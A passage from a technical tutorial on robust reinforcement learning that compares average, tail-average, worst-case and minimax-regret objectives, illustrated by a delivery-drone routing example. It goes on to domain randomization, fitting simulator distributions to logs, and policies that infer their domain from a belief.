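Now let the probabilities of calm, moderate and strong wind be 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The averages become

- short: 0.1 × 10 + 0.1 × 8 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.4
- middle: 0.1 × 8.5 + 0.1 × 7 + 0.8 × 3.5 = 4.35
- long: 0.1 × 6 + 0.1 × 6 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.2

The long route now has the best average, whereas on the coast described earlier the middle route had the best, with 5.55 against 5.5 for the long route and 5.4 for the short one. To defend an average, a designer therefore needs evidence of how often each domain will occur in use. Using equal weights also assumes that the domains occur equally often, even if the designer chose those weights out of ignorance.

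Average return can be a poor guide even when the domain frequencies are right. Dennis and colleagues give an example with five domains, in which a return of 75 or more is a success. One policy earns 75 in every domain. Five others each earn 100 in four domains and 0 in the remaining one, and each fails in a different domain. With equal weights, each risky policy averages 80 and the safe one averages 75. Reweighting the domains can't give the safe policy the highest average, because the averages of the five risky policies always have a mean of 80, so at least one of them is 80 or more.

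Simulated robots show similar gaps. You et al. trained a hopping robot on densities and frictions drawn from a Gaussian distribution. It averaged 1,993 across all test runs but only 593 in the worst tenth. A robot trained with EPOpt averaged less overall, 1,455, and slightly more in the worst tenth, 664, but the results varied so much between random seeds that the difference in the worst tenth means little.

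Rare failures also have little influence on training. If returns lie between 0 and 1, failing completely in one domain out of a thousand lowers the average by at most 0.001. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove that a policy can count as nearly optimal while pursuing the wrong goal in every critical domain, if those domains are rarer than the margin by which training falls short of the optimum.

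A tail average gives such failures more weight if the tail is narrow enough. The designer then needs reliable probabilities for the bad domains, which often have the fewest records. Narrow tails can also make learning harder. Rajeswaran and colleagues found that training with a small $\epsilon$ from the start was unstable, so they began with $\epsilon=1$. In the quadruped experiments, methods that targeted the tail directly tended to learn less from successful episodes.

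### The worst case covers every distribution

Worst-case return can do without weights because it already allows for all of them. For any policy,

$$\min_{q}\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim q}\left[J(\pi,\theta)\right]=\min_{\theta\in\Theta}J(\pi,\theta),$$

where $q$ ranges over all probability distributions on the family. An average can't be lower than the smallest number in it, so the left side is at least as large as the right. A distribution that puts all its probability on the policy's worst domain makes them equal. The long route's worst case of 5 therefore guarantees an average of at least 5 in any climate made up of these three winds. By the same argument, a maximum regret of 1.5 limits the average regret to 1.5 in every such climate.

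The tail average is also the lowest average return over all distributions $q$ with $q(\theta)\le p(\theta)/\epsilon$. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this interpretation for the returns of whole episodes. With three equally likely winds and $\epsilon=2/3$, no wind may have a probability above 1/2, so the lowest average comes from splitting the probability equally between the two worst winds. Lowering $\epsilon$ to 1/3 allows one wind to have all the probability, so the tail average becomes the worst case.

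*Robust Successor Features* (2026) criticizes worst-case analysis as too pessimistic because it treats the environment as an adversary, and describes averaging over the uncertainty set as an alternative. Averaging again requires a distribution, so it helps only a designer who can justify one. Pessimism can still reduce the reward, however. In a valley that is always calm, the long route earns 6, while the short one would earn 10.

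Someone who defends the worst-case measure can do so without knowing how likely strong wind is, but they have to justify which winds the family includes, because adding one stronger wind can change the result completely.

### A domain that no policy can solve

Add a fourth wind, a storm in which every route returns 0. With equal weights and a tail covering the worst two of the four winds, the measures are:

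| Measure | Short | Middle | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 5 | 4.75 | 4.25 |
| Tail average | 1 | 1.75 | 2.5 |
| Worst case | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Maximum regret | 3 | 1.5 | 4 |

The worst case no longer distinguishes between the routes. Leaving the drone in its hangar would return 0 in every wind and tie with them. No route could have done better in the storm, so every route has zero regret there and the maximum regrets are unchanged. The tail average still ranks the routes, but it would not if the tail covered only the worst quarter.

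When no policy can do well in one of the domains, a small difference between policies there can be worse for the worst-case rule than a tie. In another example from Dennis and colleagues, one policy earns 0 in both of two domains, while a second earns 100 in one and −1 in the other. The worst-case rule selects the first policy because its lowest score is 0 rather than −1. Minimax regret selects the second, which is the sensible choice, because its maximum regret is 1, compared with 100 for the first.

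Abdel Sadek and colleagues observed the problem in training. A simulated mouse searched mazes for cheese, while an adversary collected mazes in which the mouse earned little reward. For most training distributions, the cheese was out of reach in about 80% of the collected mazes, compared with roughly 18% of ordinary training mazes. The resulting agents performed poorly even in ordinary mazes. They think this was probably because the mouse rarely earned any reward in the adversary's mazes and so had nothing to learn from.

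Removing unsolvable domains solves the problem if the designer can identify them. Algorithms for worst-case objectives usually work with uncertainty sets small enough to keep the task feasible. A tie-breaking rule can also help. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) rejects a policy if another is at least as good everywhere in the uncertainty set and strictly better somewhere. In the drone example, this rule eliminates staying in the hangar but none of the routes, since each route beats each of the others in some wind.

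### What regret needs to know

A designer who uses regret can ignore the storm only because 0 is known to be the best possible return there. If some route does work in storms and the designer failed to find it, the calculated regret of zero is wrong. Minimax regret therefore requires a defensible figure for the best achievable return in every domain, as well as a justified boundary for the family.

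Those figures can change the ranking of policies even when the policies stay the same. Suppose a surveyor finds a canyon route that earns 14 in calm air, 0 in moderate wind and −10 in strong wind. Its average is 1.33 and its maximum regret is 15, so no objective recommends it. But it raises the best calm return from 10 to 14. The maximum regrets of the short, middle and long routes become 4, 5.5 and 8, so minimax regret now favors the short route instead of the middle one. Average, tail average and worst-case return still rank the original three routes as before.

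The effect comes from taking the maximum regret over domains. Under a fixed distribution of domains, the average of the best achievable returns is the same for every policy, so minimizing average regret selects the policy with the highest average return.

Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, study how much computation is needed when the list of domains is finite. If the states and actions are also finite, finding the best return in one domain takes polynomial time, but finding a single policy with the smallest maximum regret across the list is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Their result covers memoryless policies that choose a fixed action in each state. Larger problems require estimates of regret, such as the one Dennis and colleagues obtain by training a second agent for comparison.

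Low regret doesn't guarantee an acceptable result. Suppose the company loses a drone whenever the return falls below 4. Only the long route avoids this in all three winds, but minimax regret selects the middle route, which earns 3.5 in strong wind. Dennis and colleagues prove that minimax regret avoids such mistakes when the gap between failing and successful returns is wider than the range within each group. That condition fails here because the gap is 1.5, from 3.5 to 5, while successful returns range from 5 to 10. If losing a drone is that serious, the reward should reflect it. Replacing both failing returns with −10 makes the maximum regrets 15, 15 and 4, so minimax regret selects the long route.

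The choice also depends on when the designer learns what the wind is. Lutz and colleagues consider cases where someone identifies the domain just before use but can prepare only a few policies. In their benchmarks, adding a second policy always reduced maximum regret more than any later addition, often to nearly zero. If the drone company had a wind gauge, approving just the short and long routes would bring its maximum regret to zero.

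## Building the family and training on random samples from it

A designer can train for a high average return with domain randomization, which runs each training episode in a randomly drawn domain. Muratore, Gienger and Peters recount in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* that roboticists were adding random noise to simulated sensors and motors by 1995. Later projects also randomized the simulator's images and physics, and policies trained this way have flown a real drone and turned a cube in a robot hand.

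### From a list of parameters to a trained policy

The designer starts by listing every uncertain property of the target. For a motorized plate that has to keep a ball at its centre, Muratore and colleagues listed 21 quantities, including the ball's mass and radius, the gear ratio, several kinds of friction, the smallest voltage that moves each motor, and a delay of up to 0.06 seconds between a command and its effect. Any quantity left off the list keeps its simulator value in every episode, and the policy may come to depend on that value.

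Each quantity then needs a range or a distribution. Muratore and colleagues started from the manufacturer's figures and gave many quantities a normal distribution with a standard deviation of about 20% of the mean. They did this even for gravity, which doesn't vary that much in any laboratory, so the variation presumably stands in for other errors in the model.

Drawing every quantity separately can produce physically impossible combinations. A ball's moment of inertia follows from its mass $m$ and radius $r$, so Muratore and colleagues drew those two and computed the inertia as $\tfrac{2}{5}mr^2$. Other correlations have exceptions. The drone company's large parcels may usually be heavy, but if the designer excludes large, light parcels from training, a box of pillows will be outside the family. It is safer to exclude only combinations that can't occur.

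Training repeats two steps. The simulator draws a domain $\theta_i$ from the distribution $p$ at the start of each episode and keeps it until the end. After a batch of $m$ episodes, the learning algorithm updates the policy on all of them together, using the fact that

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim p}\left[J(\pi,\theta)\right]\;\approx\;\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\nabla J(\pi,\theta_i),$$

where $\nabla$ is the gradient with respect to the policy's adjustable numbers. Pooling whole episodes avoids the error that comes from merging logged transitions, because each episode stays in one domain.

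The designer should also draw a separate set of domains before training and keep it for later checks. Once anyone uses those domains to choose the range, the best training run or when to stop, they are no longer a fair test, so each of those choices needs its own set.

### Choosing the width of the range

Suppose the drone's designer trains only on calm and moderate wind, equally often. The short route then has the best average, 9, but in strong wind it earns 2, while the long route would have earned 5. Now suppose the designer adds strong wind and two kinds of gale to the training range. In each gale, the short route earns 0, the middle route 1 and the long route 4. Over the five equally likely winds, the averages are 4 for the short route, 4.2 for the middle and 5 for the long. Training now selects the long route, which earns 6 on a calm day instead of the short route's 10. A policy that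 could identify the wind during the flight might avoid much of the loss in both cases.

Hamed and colleagues tested the effect of the training range's width on 18 simulated control tasks, such as walking, hopping, balancing a pole and spinning an object with a finger. They multiplied five physical properties (mass, damping, motor strength, friction and the length of the robot's links) by random factors. The narrowest training range had no variation, and the widest used factors between 0.5 and 1.8 for mass. They tested each policy on two fixed sets of 15 domains, with ten episodes in each domain. One set stayed near the normal values. The other, the shifted set, used factors further from normal, such as 0.70 to 0.85 or 1.15 to 1.30 for mass.

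Training on a wider range did not reliably improve transfer. On the tests near the normal values, training with the narrowest randomization often beat training with none, and widening the range further could reduce the gain. On the shifted tests, the two widest ranges did not consistently beat the narrower ones, even though they contained every test domain. In the finger-spinning task, agents trained on the narrow range did well on shifted domains outside that range.

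Hamed and colleagues explain this as a trade-off: a wider range covers more, but makes the task harder to learn and leaves less experience in any one region. The published ranges show how thin the experience becomes. If the five factors vary independently, the share of training domains that have all five in the shifted test ranges is as follows:

| Training range | Mass factor | Friction factor | Share of training in the shifted region |
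|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.85–1.15 | 0.7–1.3 | 0 |
| Moderate | 0.80–1.20 | 0.6–1.4 | 0.2% |
| Broad | 0.70–1.30 | 0.5–1.5 | 3.1% |
| Extensive | 0.50–1.80 | 0.3–2.0 | 0.2% |

Going from the broad range to the extensive one cuts the relevant experience by a factor of 16. Adding uncertain parameters would dilute it further. Dilution can't be the whole explanation, though, since training on the narrow range worked well on finger-spinning with no such experience.

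The study also compared three learning algorithms. PPO learns only from fresh experience, SAC reuses stored experience, and TD-MPC2 learns a model of the dynamics and plans with it. Randomization could help all three and did not consistently favour any of them. They differed more in training efficiency. SAC and TD-MPC2 generally needed fewer simulated steps, but PPO often reached a good policy in less wall-clock time because it ran 2,048 copies of the simulator at once, while the other two ran one copy, as is standard for them. A designer with a fast simulator therefore has a practical reason to use PPO, though a parallel version of SAC might close the gap.

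For the transfer tests, Hamed and colleagues used the best of several training runs, so the results don't show how often a run goes wrong. Every target was also another setting of the same simulator, so the tests could not reveal errors in the simulator itself. The modest practical lesson is to train at several widths and compare the policies on domains set aside for that purpose.

Automatic schemes choose the width during training. Hamed and colleagues mention automatic domain randomization, which comes from a 2019 project to solve a Rubik's cube with a robot hand. Training begins with little or no variation. The program regularly tests the policy at the edge of the current range and moves the edge outwards when the return there passes a threshold, or inwards when the policy does badly. This way, the policy learns the easy domains before it trains on the hardest ones. But the final width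 depends on what the policy can learn. If the edge settles at a wind of 12 metres per second, the designer knows how much wind the policy can handle, but still doesn't know how hard the wind blows at the delivery site.

### Fitting the distribution to recorded data

Offline domain randomization uses logs from the real system to choose the training distribution, without further trials on that system. Fickinger and colleagues describe several versions. DROID adjusts the simulator until it reproduces a single human demonstration. BayesSim trains a model to predict plausible parameter values from recorded runs. DROPO fits a normal distribution over the parameters, including their correlations. According to Fickinger and colleagues, DROPO transfers better than DROID, BayesSim and uniform randomization on standard benchmarks.

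Their theory covers the approach that DROPO takes. Let $p_\phi$ be a normal distribution over $\theta$ with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and write $\phi=(\mu,\Sigma)$. From $N$ logged transitions, the method picks

$$\hat\phi_N=\arg\max_{\phi}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim p_\phi}\left[P_\theta(s'_i\mid s_i,a_i)\right],$$

the distribution that makes the log most probable. The policy then trains on domains drawn from it.

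Fickinger and colleagues prove that $\hat\phi_N$ converges to $(\theta^*,0)$, where $\theta^*$ is the real system's parameter. The fitted mean approaches the truth and the fitted spread approaches zero. Besides a true parameter inside the simulator's range, the proof needs four assumptions:

- The simulator's transition probabilities are bounded and change continuously with $\theta$.
- The search for $\phi$ stays within a closed, bounded region.
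- No candidate distribution gives a logged transition a probability density below some positive constant.
- Only the exact parameter, with no spread, reproduces the real transition probabilities on the states and actions in the log.

Under these conditions, the probability that the fit is wrong by more than any chosen amount goes to zero. A fifth assumption, a limit on how fast the log-probability of a transition can change with $\phi$, strengthens this to convergence with probability one. The third assumption excludes ordinary Gaussian noise, but the first result still holds under a weaker condition on how often very improbable transitions occur. The transitions also need not be independent if a fixed policy collected them.

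The fourth assumption is the hardest to satisfy. Suppose the wind pushes the drone sideways by $\theta$ metres on each flight, plus random noise with a known variance of 1. A fitted distribution with variance $\sigma^2$ predicts drifts with variance $1+\sigma^2$. Drifts logged in a single valley, where $\theta$ is constant, have variance 1, so a long log rules out every $\sigma^2$ except zero. Suppose instead that the log records only success or failure and that $\theta$ is the probability of success. Every distribution with a mean of 0.5 predicts success half the time, so no amount of data can distinguish a distribution with zero variance from a wide one. Fickinger and colleagues show that when the data can't identify a single distribution, the fit approaches the set of distributions that explain the data equally well, but they can't determine how large that set is.

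Convergence to a single point suits a company that serves one valley, but it is less useful to a designer whose target may be any of many valleys, because the fitted distribution describes the system that produced the log. Logs from several valleys can help. If the wind's push varies between them with a standard deviation of 2, the pooled drifts have variance $1+4=5$, and the fit recovers the right spread. The fit would not recover the spread from success-or-failure data, since the formula treats every transition as if it had a new $\theta$. A likelihood with one $\theta$ per valley could distinguish a wide spread from a narrow one, because a wide spread would make successes cluster in some valleys.

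Short logs create another problem because the fitted spread measures how much $\theta$ seems to vary between transitions, not how unsure the designer should be about $\mu$. With four logged drifts from one valley, the estimate of the mean has a standard error of 0.5 metres. Yet the formula gives a spread of exactly zero whenever the sample variance is below 1, which happens in about three logs out of four. The policy would then train in only one domain, and probably the wrong one. A designer with little data should therefore add a margin for estimation error. The theorem doesn't supply this margin because it concerns only the limit of a very long log.

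If the simulator can't match the real system at any setting, the fit still converges to the best available approximation. Let $\Delta$ be the largest total variation distance between the real transition probabilities and the fitted average ones, let $H$ be the number of steps in an episode, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. The proof by Fickinger and colleagues shows that the policy's regret in the real system is at most its regret in the fitted model plus $2H^2\Delta$, although they state the theorem with a factor of 4. Over 100 steps, returns can't differ by more than 100, so the bound is informative only for $\Delta$ below 0.005. The theorem also treats the fitted average as a single domain, as if $\theta$ changed at every step. It therefore applies to a policy trained with one domain per episode only when the fitted spread is close to zero.

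### How fast the loss shrinks in linear control

For one class of problems, theory does say how wide the range should be for a given amount of data. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, study a system whose next state is a linear function of the current state $x_t$ and control $u_t$:

$$x_{t+1}=A\,x_t+B\,u_t+w_t.$$

Here $w_t$ is Gaussian noise, and $\theta$ contains all the unknown entries of the matrices $A$ and $B$. The policy is also linear, $u_t=Kx_t$, and its cost $C(K,\theta)$ is the long-run average of a quadratic penalty on states and controls. The regret is the excess cost, which is $C(K,\theta^*)$ minus the lowest cost any linear policy could achieve on the real system.

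The designer first records $N$ trajectories on the real system while applying random controls. $N$ counts these real experiments, and has nothing to do with how many random domains the simulator later produces. A least-squares fit gives an estimate $\hat\theta$, and the data also give an ellipsoid around it that contains $\theta^*$ with high probability. Fujinami and colleagues compare three ways to continue:

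| Method | Controller it selects | Main term in the bound on excess cost |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalence | Best for the estimate $\hat\theta$ | $\operatorname{tr}(HF^{-1})/N$ |
| Domain randomization | Best on average over the ellipsoid | $\operatorname{tr}(HF^{-1})/N$ |
| Robust control | Smallest maximum regret over the ellipsoid | $d\,\lVert HF^{-1}\rVert/N$ |

The table omits constant factors. $F$ measures how much information one trajectory gives about $\theta$, $H$ measures how steeply the cost rises when the design uses a wrong $\theta$, and $d$ is the number of unknown entries. The trace $\operatorname{tr}$ sums the contributions of all error directions, whereas the last row multiplies the largest contribution by $d$. If three directions contribute 10, 1 and 1, the main term is $12/N$ for the first two methods and $30/N$ for robust control.

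Earlier analyses of robust control had shown only that the excess cost falls as $1/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the number of experiments. At that rate, cutting the excess cost to a tenth takes a hundred times as many experiments, compared with ten times as many at $1/N$. Fujinami and colleagues prove the $1/N$ rate for both robust control and domain randomization. It was already known for certainty equivalence, which simply trusts the estimate. Once data is plentiful, domain randomization therefore has the same rate as certainty equivalence, provided that the randomization range shrinks as data comes in.

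The cost is flat near its minimum, so the excess cost there grows with the square of the error in $\hat\theta$. That error falls roughly as $1/\sqrt N$, so the excess cost falls roughly as $1/N$. Randomization adds a term proportional to the variance of the training distribution. The ellipsoid's width also falls as $1/\sqrt N$, so this variance falls as $1/N$. If the designer kept the range fixed as $N$ grew, the added term would not shrink and the bound would level off.

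Randomization should help most when data is scarce, as a one-dimensional example from Fujinami and colleagues suggests. The real system multiplies its state by 1.05 at each step, so the state grows unless the controller acts. The estimate of this multiplier is 1.01, for which the best controller is $K=-0.0424$. On the real system, this controller leaves a multiplier of $1.05-0.0424=1.0076$, so the state still grows without limit. If the designer instead randomizes the multiplier between 0.96 and 1.06, the average cost is infinite unless the controller stabilizes almost the whole range. This forces $K$ below −0.06, which brings the real multiplier below 0.99. The range must be narrower than 2, because a single $K$ shifts every multiplier by the same amount and must leave them all between −1 and 1.

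In simulations of a system with three state variables, repeated with 500 random seeds, randomization and robust control both stabilized the system with fewer experiments than certainty equivalence. With more data, randomization converged faster than robust control. The proof doesn't yet explain the early advantage. Its bound requires more data for randomization than for certainty equivalence, and it covers only very small ranges, with a diameter of at most 1/256 in the entries of $A$ and $B$.

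Linearity matters because it makes the best controller change smoothly with $\theta$. The drone's best route instead switches abruptly at the wind strength where the short and long routes are equally good. If the real wind is near that strength, a small error in the estimate can select the wrong route, and the loss is then proportional to the error instead of its square, so it would fall as $1/\sqrt N$. A walking robot whose foot either clears a step or catches on it could have a similar problem. Fujinami and colleagues also assume that the real system is exactly linear, and leave open what happens when the model has the wrong form. They did find the same pattern on a simulated pendulum, which is nonlinear. Randomization beat certainty equivalence with little data and matched its rate later.

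### Overfitting the sampled domains

No simulator can run every domain in a continuous range, so the algorithm used by Fujinami and colleagues draws a finite list of systems at the start and reuses it throughout. A policy can overfit this list just as it can overfit a single simulator, and its average return on the list will then overestimate its average return over the whole range.

Write $J(\pi)$ for the average return over the whole distribution and $\hat J_n(\pi)$ for the average over $n$ sampled domains. Muratore and colleagues define the simulation optimization bias as

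$$b_n=\mathbb{E}\left[\max_\pi\hat J_n(\pi)\right]-\max_\pi J(\pi)\;\ge\;0.$$

The bias can't be negative, because the policy in the first term is chosen to suit the sampled domains. In the drone example, with three equally likely winds, the best route has a true average return of 6.67. A designer who samples one wind and picks the best route for it will see a return of 10, 8 or 5, which averages 7.67, so $b_1=1$. With two sampled winds, the average is 7.11 and the bias falls to 0.44. The selected route is also worse than it appears. With one sampled wind, the designer picks the short route two times out of three and the long route otherwise, so the true average return of the selected route is only 6.33 in expectation.

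Drawing new domains throughout training makes the list longer and the bias smaller, but it doesn't reveal when the list is long enough. Muratore and colleagues answer this by estimating the optimality gap of a trained policy $\pi_c$, the candidate:

$$G(\pi_c)=\max_\pi J(\pi)-J(\pi_c),\qquad \hat G_n(\pi_c)=\max_\pi\hat J_n(\pi)-\hat J_n(\pi_c).$$

The estimate uses fresh domains that the candidate was not trained on. On average it exceeds the true gap by exactly $b_n$, so it is conservative. If the candidate is the long route, the true gap is 6.67 − 5.67 = 1. With one fresh wind, the estimate is 4, 2 or 0, and its average is 2, which is the true gap plus the bias of 1.

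Their algorithm, SPOTA, turns this into a stopping rule. In each round it

1. trains a candidate on a set of sampled domains, five in the first round;
2. trains 20 reference policies, each starting from the candidate and each on its own fresh domains;
3. runs the candidate and each reference in that reference's domains, with the same starting states and noise, and records how much better the reference does;
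4. computes an upper limit on the mean difference and stops if the limit is below a threshold, or else starts again with more domains.

To compute the limit, SPOTA resamples the recorded differences 1,000 times, with replacement, and takes the mean of each sample. It then doubles the original mean and subtracts the fifth percentile of the new means. If the original mean is 40 and the fifth percentile is 34, the limit is 80 − 34 = 46. In the experiments, training stopped at a limit of 46.42 for the ball-balancing plate and 55.14 for a cart that balances a pole, below the researchers' chosen thresholds of 50 and 60. Simulated episodes lasted up to 2,000 steps for the plate and 2,500 for the cart, with a reward of at most 1 per step.

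Muratore and colleagues give the limit a confidence of roughly 95%, which is probably too high. Their learning algorithm can't guarantee a good reference policy, and a badly trained one makes the candidate look better than it is. When a reference does worse than the candidate, SPOTA looks for a better one and records a difference of zero if it finds none, but this only partly fixes the problem. The random redrawing also treats the differences from one reference as independent, which they aren't. And a test repeated after every failure has more than one chance to pass by luck.

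The gap is also narrower than regret, because it compares the candidate's average only with that of the best single policy for the whole distribution. The short route has a gap of zero when the winds are equally likely, but it still earns 3 less than the long route on a windy day. The method also takes a lot of computation. Each round trains 21 policies to obtain one, and in the first round the candidate trains on only 5 of the 25 sampled domains.

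Muratore and colleagues tested the resulting policies on the real machines, with 40 runs per policy on the plate and 10 on the cart. PPO policies trained in a single simulated domain had solved both tasks in simulation, but on the real machines they failed in all but two runs on the plate and in every run on the cart. SPOTA's policies succeeded in most cases, as did policies trained with EPOpt, the tail-average method, which lacks SPOTA's stopping rule. The trials are therefore good evidence for randomizing the physics, but they provide little evidence about whether the stopping rule improved the policies.

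The estimated gap applies only if the target comes from the training distribution. All the policies did worse on the real cart than in simulation, and Muratore and colleagues suspect the cause was effects missing from the simulator, such as heavy wear on a plastic gear. Since none of the sampled domains included that wear, sampling more domains would not have exposed the problem.

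## Policies that infer the domain while acting

So far the drone has had to choose a route without knowing the wind. Suppose it can pay 0.5 units of return to measure the wind before take-off, for example by sending up a small balloon, and then fly the best route for what it finds. Its returns become 9.5 in calm air, 7.5 in moderate wind and 4.5 in strong wind. With equally likely winds, and a tail covering the worst two, the options compare as follows:

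| Option | Average | Tail average | Worst case | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 6.67 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Middle | 6.33 | 5.25 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Long | 5.67 | 5.5 | 5 | 4 |
| Measure, then choose | 7.17 | 6 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

Measuring the wind improves every criterion except the worst case. The long route already achieves the highest possible return in strong wind, so a measurement is worth nothing to a designer who considers only the worst case. For a designer who considers the average, it is worth up to 1 unit of return, because always knowing the wind would raise the average from 6.67 to 7.67.

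To learn to measure its domain, an agent has to train on problems where the domain is hidden. Training a separate expert for each domain can't teach this, because a drone that already knew the wind, for example, would have no reason to measure it. Most robots also have no sensor for the quantity that matters, so they need a history-dependent policy, often a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from one step to the next.

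### Acting on a belief about the domain

The standard model for such problems is the partially observable MDP, or POMDP, in which part of the state is hidden from the agent. Here the hidden part is the domain. The agent keeps a belief $b(\theta)$, a probability for each domain, and updates it by Bayes' rule after every transition:

$$b'(\theta)\;\propto\;b(\theta)\,P_\theta(s'\mid s,a).$$

Suppose the drone has no balloon but can hover briefly and see whether a gust hits it. The chance of a gust is 0.1 in calm air, 0.5 in moderate wind and 0.9 in strong wind. Starting from equal probabilities, a gust changes the belief to 0.07, 0.33 and 0.60, and the long route has the best expected return, 5.4. If no gust comes, the belief is 0.60, 0.33 and 0.07, and the short route is best at 8.8. The two results are equally likely, so the expected return is 7.1 on average. The information from hovering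 therefore raises the expected return by about 0.43. If hovering carried a penalty of 0.5, the drone should take the short route without hovering.

For a given belief, the expected return of each route is a weighted sum of its three returns, and the drone takes the route with the largest sum. The highest expected return is therefore a piecewise linear and convex function of the belief. Many POMDP planners depend on this shape because it lets them store the function as a list of vectors. For the drone, these vectors are the rows of the original table.

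Ceriscioli and Mohan (2026), in *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, prove that the shape survives when the agent doesn't know how its environment has changed. Their motivating example is a delivery rover that moves to a place with different friction, visibility and mechanical stress. They split the state into variables $v_1,\dots,v_n$, each with its own transition rule $T_i$, which depends on the action $a$ and on that variable's direct causes, $\mathrm{pa}(v_i)$. A change of domain is an intervention $\sigma$ that alters some of these rules and leaves the rest alone. The agent may not see the full state either, so it keeps a joint belief over states and interventions:

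$$b'(s',\sigma)\;\propto\;O(s',o')\sum_s b(s,\sigma)\prod_{i=1}^{n}T_i\big(v'_i\mid a,\mathrm{pa}(v'_i);\sigma\big).$$

$O(s',o')$ is 1 if the new observation $o'$ fits the new state $s'$, and 0 otherwise. The agent needs a joint belief over the state and the domain because one observation can be evidence about both. If the rover advances less than expected, the ground may be slippery or its position estimate may have been wrong.

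Their theorem covers a finite planning horizon and assumes that the designer supplies the set of possible interventions in advance and knows the causal structure and the original transition rules. The result is perhaps less surprising than it sounds, since an unknown but fixed intervention is one more hidden state variable, and finite-horizon POMDPs were already known to have this shape. Planning can still take a lot of computation, because the number of linear pieces can grow very quickly with the horizon. The paper proves its results but does not test them in experiments. The causal form adds a compact way to describe the family and a belief that can show which part of the environment changed.

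### Limited training hides the domain too

An agent may need to infer the domain even if it observes the whole state. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot zookeeper that must find the otters in an unfamiliar zoo. It can look through every window, which works 95% of the time, or read a hand-drawn map that shows exactly where the otters are. In the training zoos, the robot can learn to read every map perfectly, so reading the map is the best policy. In new zoos it will misread some maps, and if it misreads more than 5% of them, looking through the windows would work better.

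The new zoo's map contains all the information the robot needs, but the robot is uncertain because it trained on too few maps to know how to read this one. Ghosh and colleagues model this uncertainty as an epistemic POMDP. The designer starts with a prior over possible environments and updates it on the training data. Each episode then takes place in an environment drawn from the updated distribution, and the agent doesn't see which one. If the prior is correct, a policy's expected return in this POMDP equals its expected return at test time.

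An epistemic POMDP has the same mathematics as a latent MDP, but the hidden variable represents what the training data left undecided rather than a real condition drawn at random, such as the wind. Each possible environment specifies how all the unseen zoos behave.

Ghosh and colleagues tested the idea with a guessing game. The agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and guesses its type. Each wrong guess gives a reward of -1, and the agent tries again with the same picture, for up to 20 guesses. They trained an agent with DQN, a standard algorithm, on 10,000 pictures. On new pictures, this agent either guessed correctly at once or repeated the same wrong answer until it ran out of guesses. An agent that tried the labels in order from most to least likely did just as well in training and better on the new pictures.

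A small example shows how much memory helps. Suppose the agent gives one label a probability of 0.64 and another 0.36. If it always guesses the likelier label, it makes 0.36 × 20 = 7.2 wrong guesses on average. If it starts with the likelier label but remembers a failure and switches to the other, it averages 0.36. An agent without memory does best by guessing at random, with probabilities proportional to the square roots of the label probabilities, 0.8 and 0.6. It then averages 0.96 wrong guesses, more than twice as many as the agent with memory.

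But randomness helps only in the right amount. Ghosh and colleagues prove that general-purpose methods for making a policy more random can do arbitrarily badly, because they don't adjust for how uncertain the agent is about each situation. They also show that the best memoryless policy under uncertainty may consist of actions that are wrong in every possible domain. The middle route is a similar compromise, because it can have the best average across winds even if another route is better in each one.

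The practical method, LEEP, trains several policies on overlapping random samples of the training levels and penalizes each for differing from a combined policy. The combined policy takes the highest probability that any member gives to each action, then rescales, so it keeps every action that is likely under at least one member. With four policies and 200 training levels per game, LEEP beat PPO on unseen levels of three video games and matched it on a fourth. With only 50 levels of the maze game, PPO's test score fell during training to below that of the untrained random policy, while LEEP's did not. The theory behind LEEP concerns memoryless policies, so these gains probably come from hedging rather than from inferring the domain. The levels also differ mainly in layout, not dynamics.

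### How much the average-optimal policy can lose

Domain randomization trains for the best average, and a designer may want to know how that policy will do in the one domain it meets. Chen and colleagues bound its regret there without using any target data. They assume that

- the target is one of the domains in the family;
- training finds the history-dependent policy with the highest average return over the family, with all domains equally likely;
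- in every domain, some policy can get from any state to any other in at most $D$ steps on average.

$D$ is the diameter, $M$ is the number of domains, and $H$ is the number of steps in an episode. The reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, so regret can't exceed $H$.

Nobody knows in detail what the trained policy does, only that no policy has a higher average. Chen and colleagues therefore construct another policy, $\hat\pi$, that they can analyse, and compare the two. Suppose $\hat\pi$ has a regret of at most $C$ in every domain. Its average regret is then also at most $C$. The trained policy $\pi^*$ has at least as high an average return, and so no more average regret:

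$$\frac1M\sum_{\theta\in\Theta}\mathrm{Reg}(\pi^*,\theta)\;\le\;\frac1M\sum_{\theta\in\Theta}\mathrm{Reg}(\hat\pi,\theta)\;\le\;C.$$

Regret is never negative, so each term on the left is at most the whole sum, which is at most $MC$. Therefore $\mathrm{Reg}(\pi^*,\theta)\le MC$ in every domain, including the target.

In the drone example without measurement, the middle route has a regret of at most 1.5 in each of three winds. The short route has the best average, so its regret must be at most 4.5 in any wind, and its largest is 3. The factor $M$ allows for a policy whose regret is all in one domain. If the domains have unequal probabilities, the same argument gives $C/p(\theta)$, so the regret in a domain that makes up 1% of training could be a hundred times that of $\hat\pi$.

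**Separated domains.** The smallest bound in terms of $H$ applies when the agent can tell any two domains apart. Every pair of domains must have a state and action for which the absolute differences between their next-state probabilities sum to at least $\delta$. An action that succeeds 50% of the time in one domain and 90% in another gives $\delta=0.8$.

The constructed policy works by elimination. It picks two remaining candidates, goes to the state where they differ most, tries the telling action many times and drops the candidate that explains the results less well. Since it doesn't yet know which domain it is in, it can't be sure how to reach that state. It tries the fastest route for each candidate in turn, for $2D$ steps each, and the correct one succeeds at least half the time. After $M-1$ eliminations, it follows the best policy for the remaining candidate. The search takes on the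 order of $DM^2/\delta^4$ steps, apart from logarithms, and multiplying by $M$ gives the bound for the trained policy:

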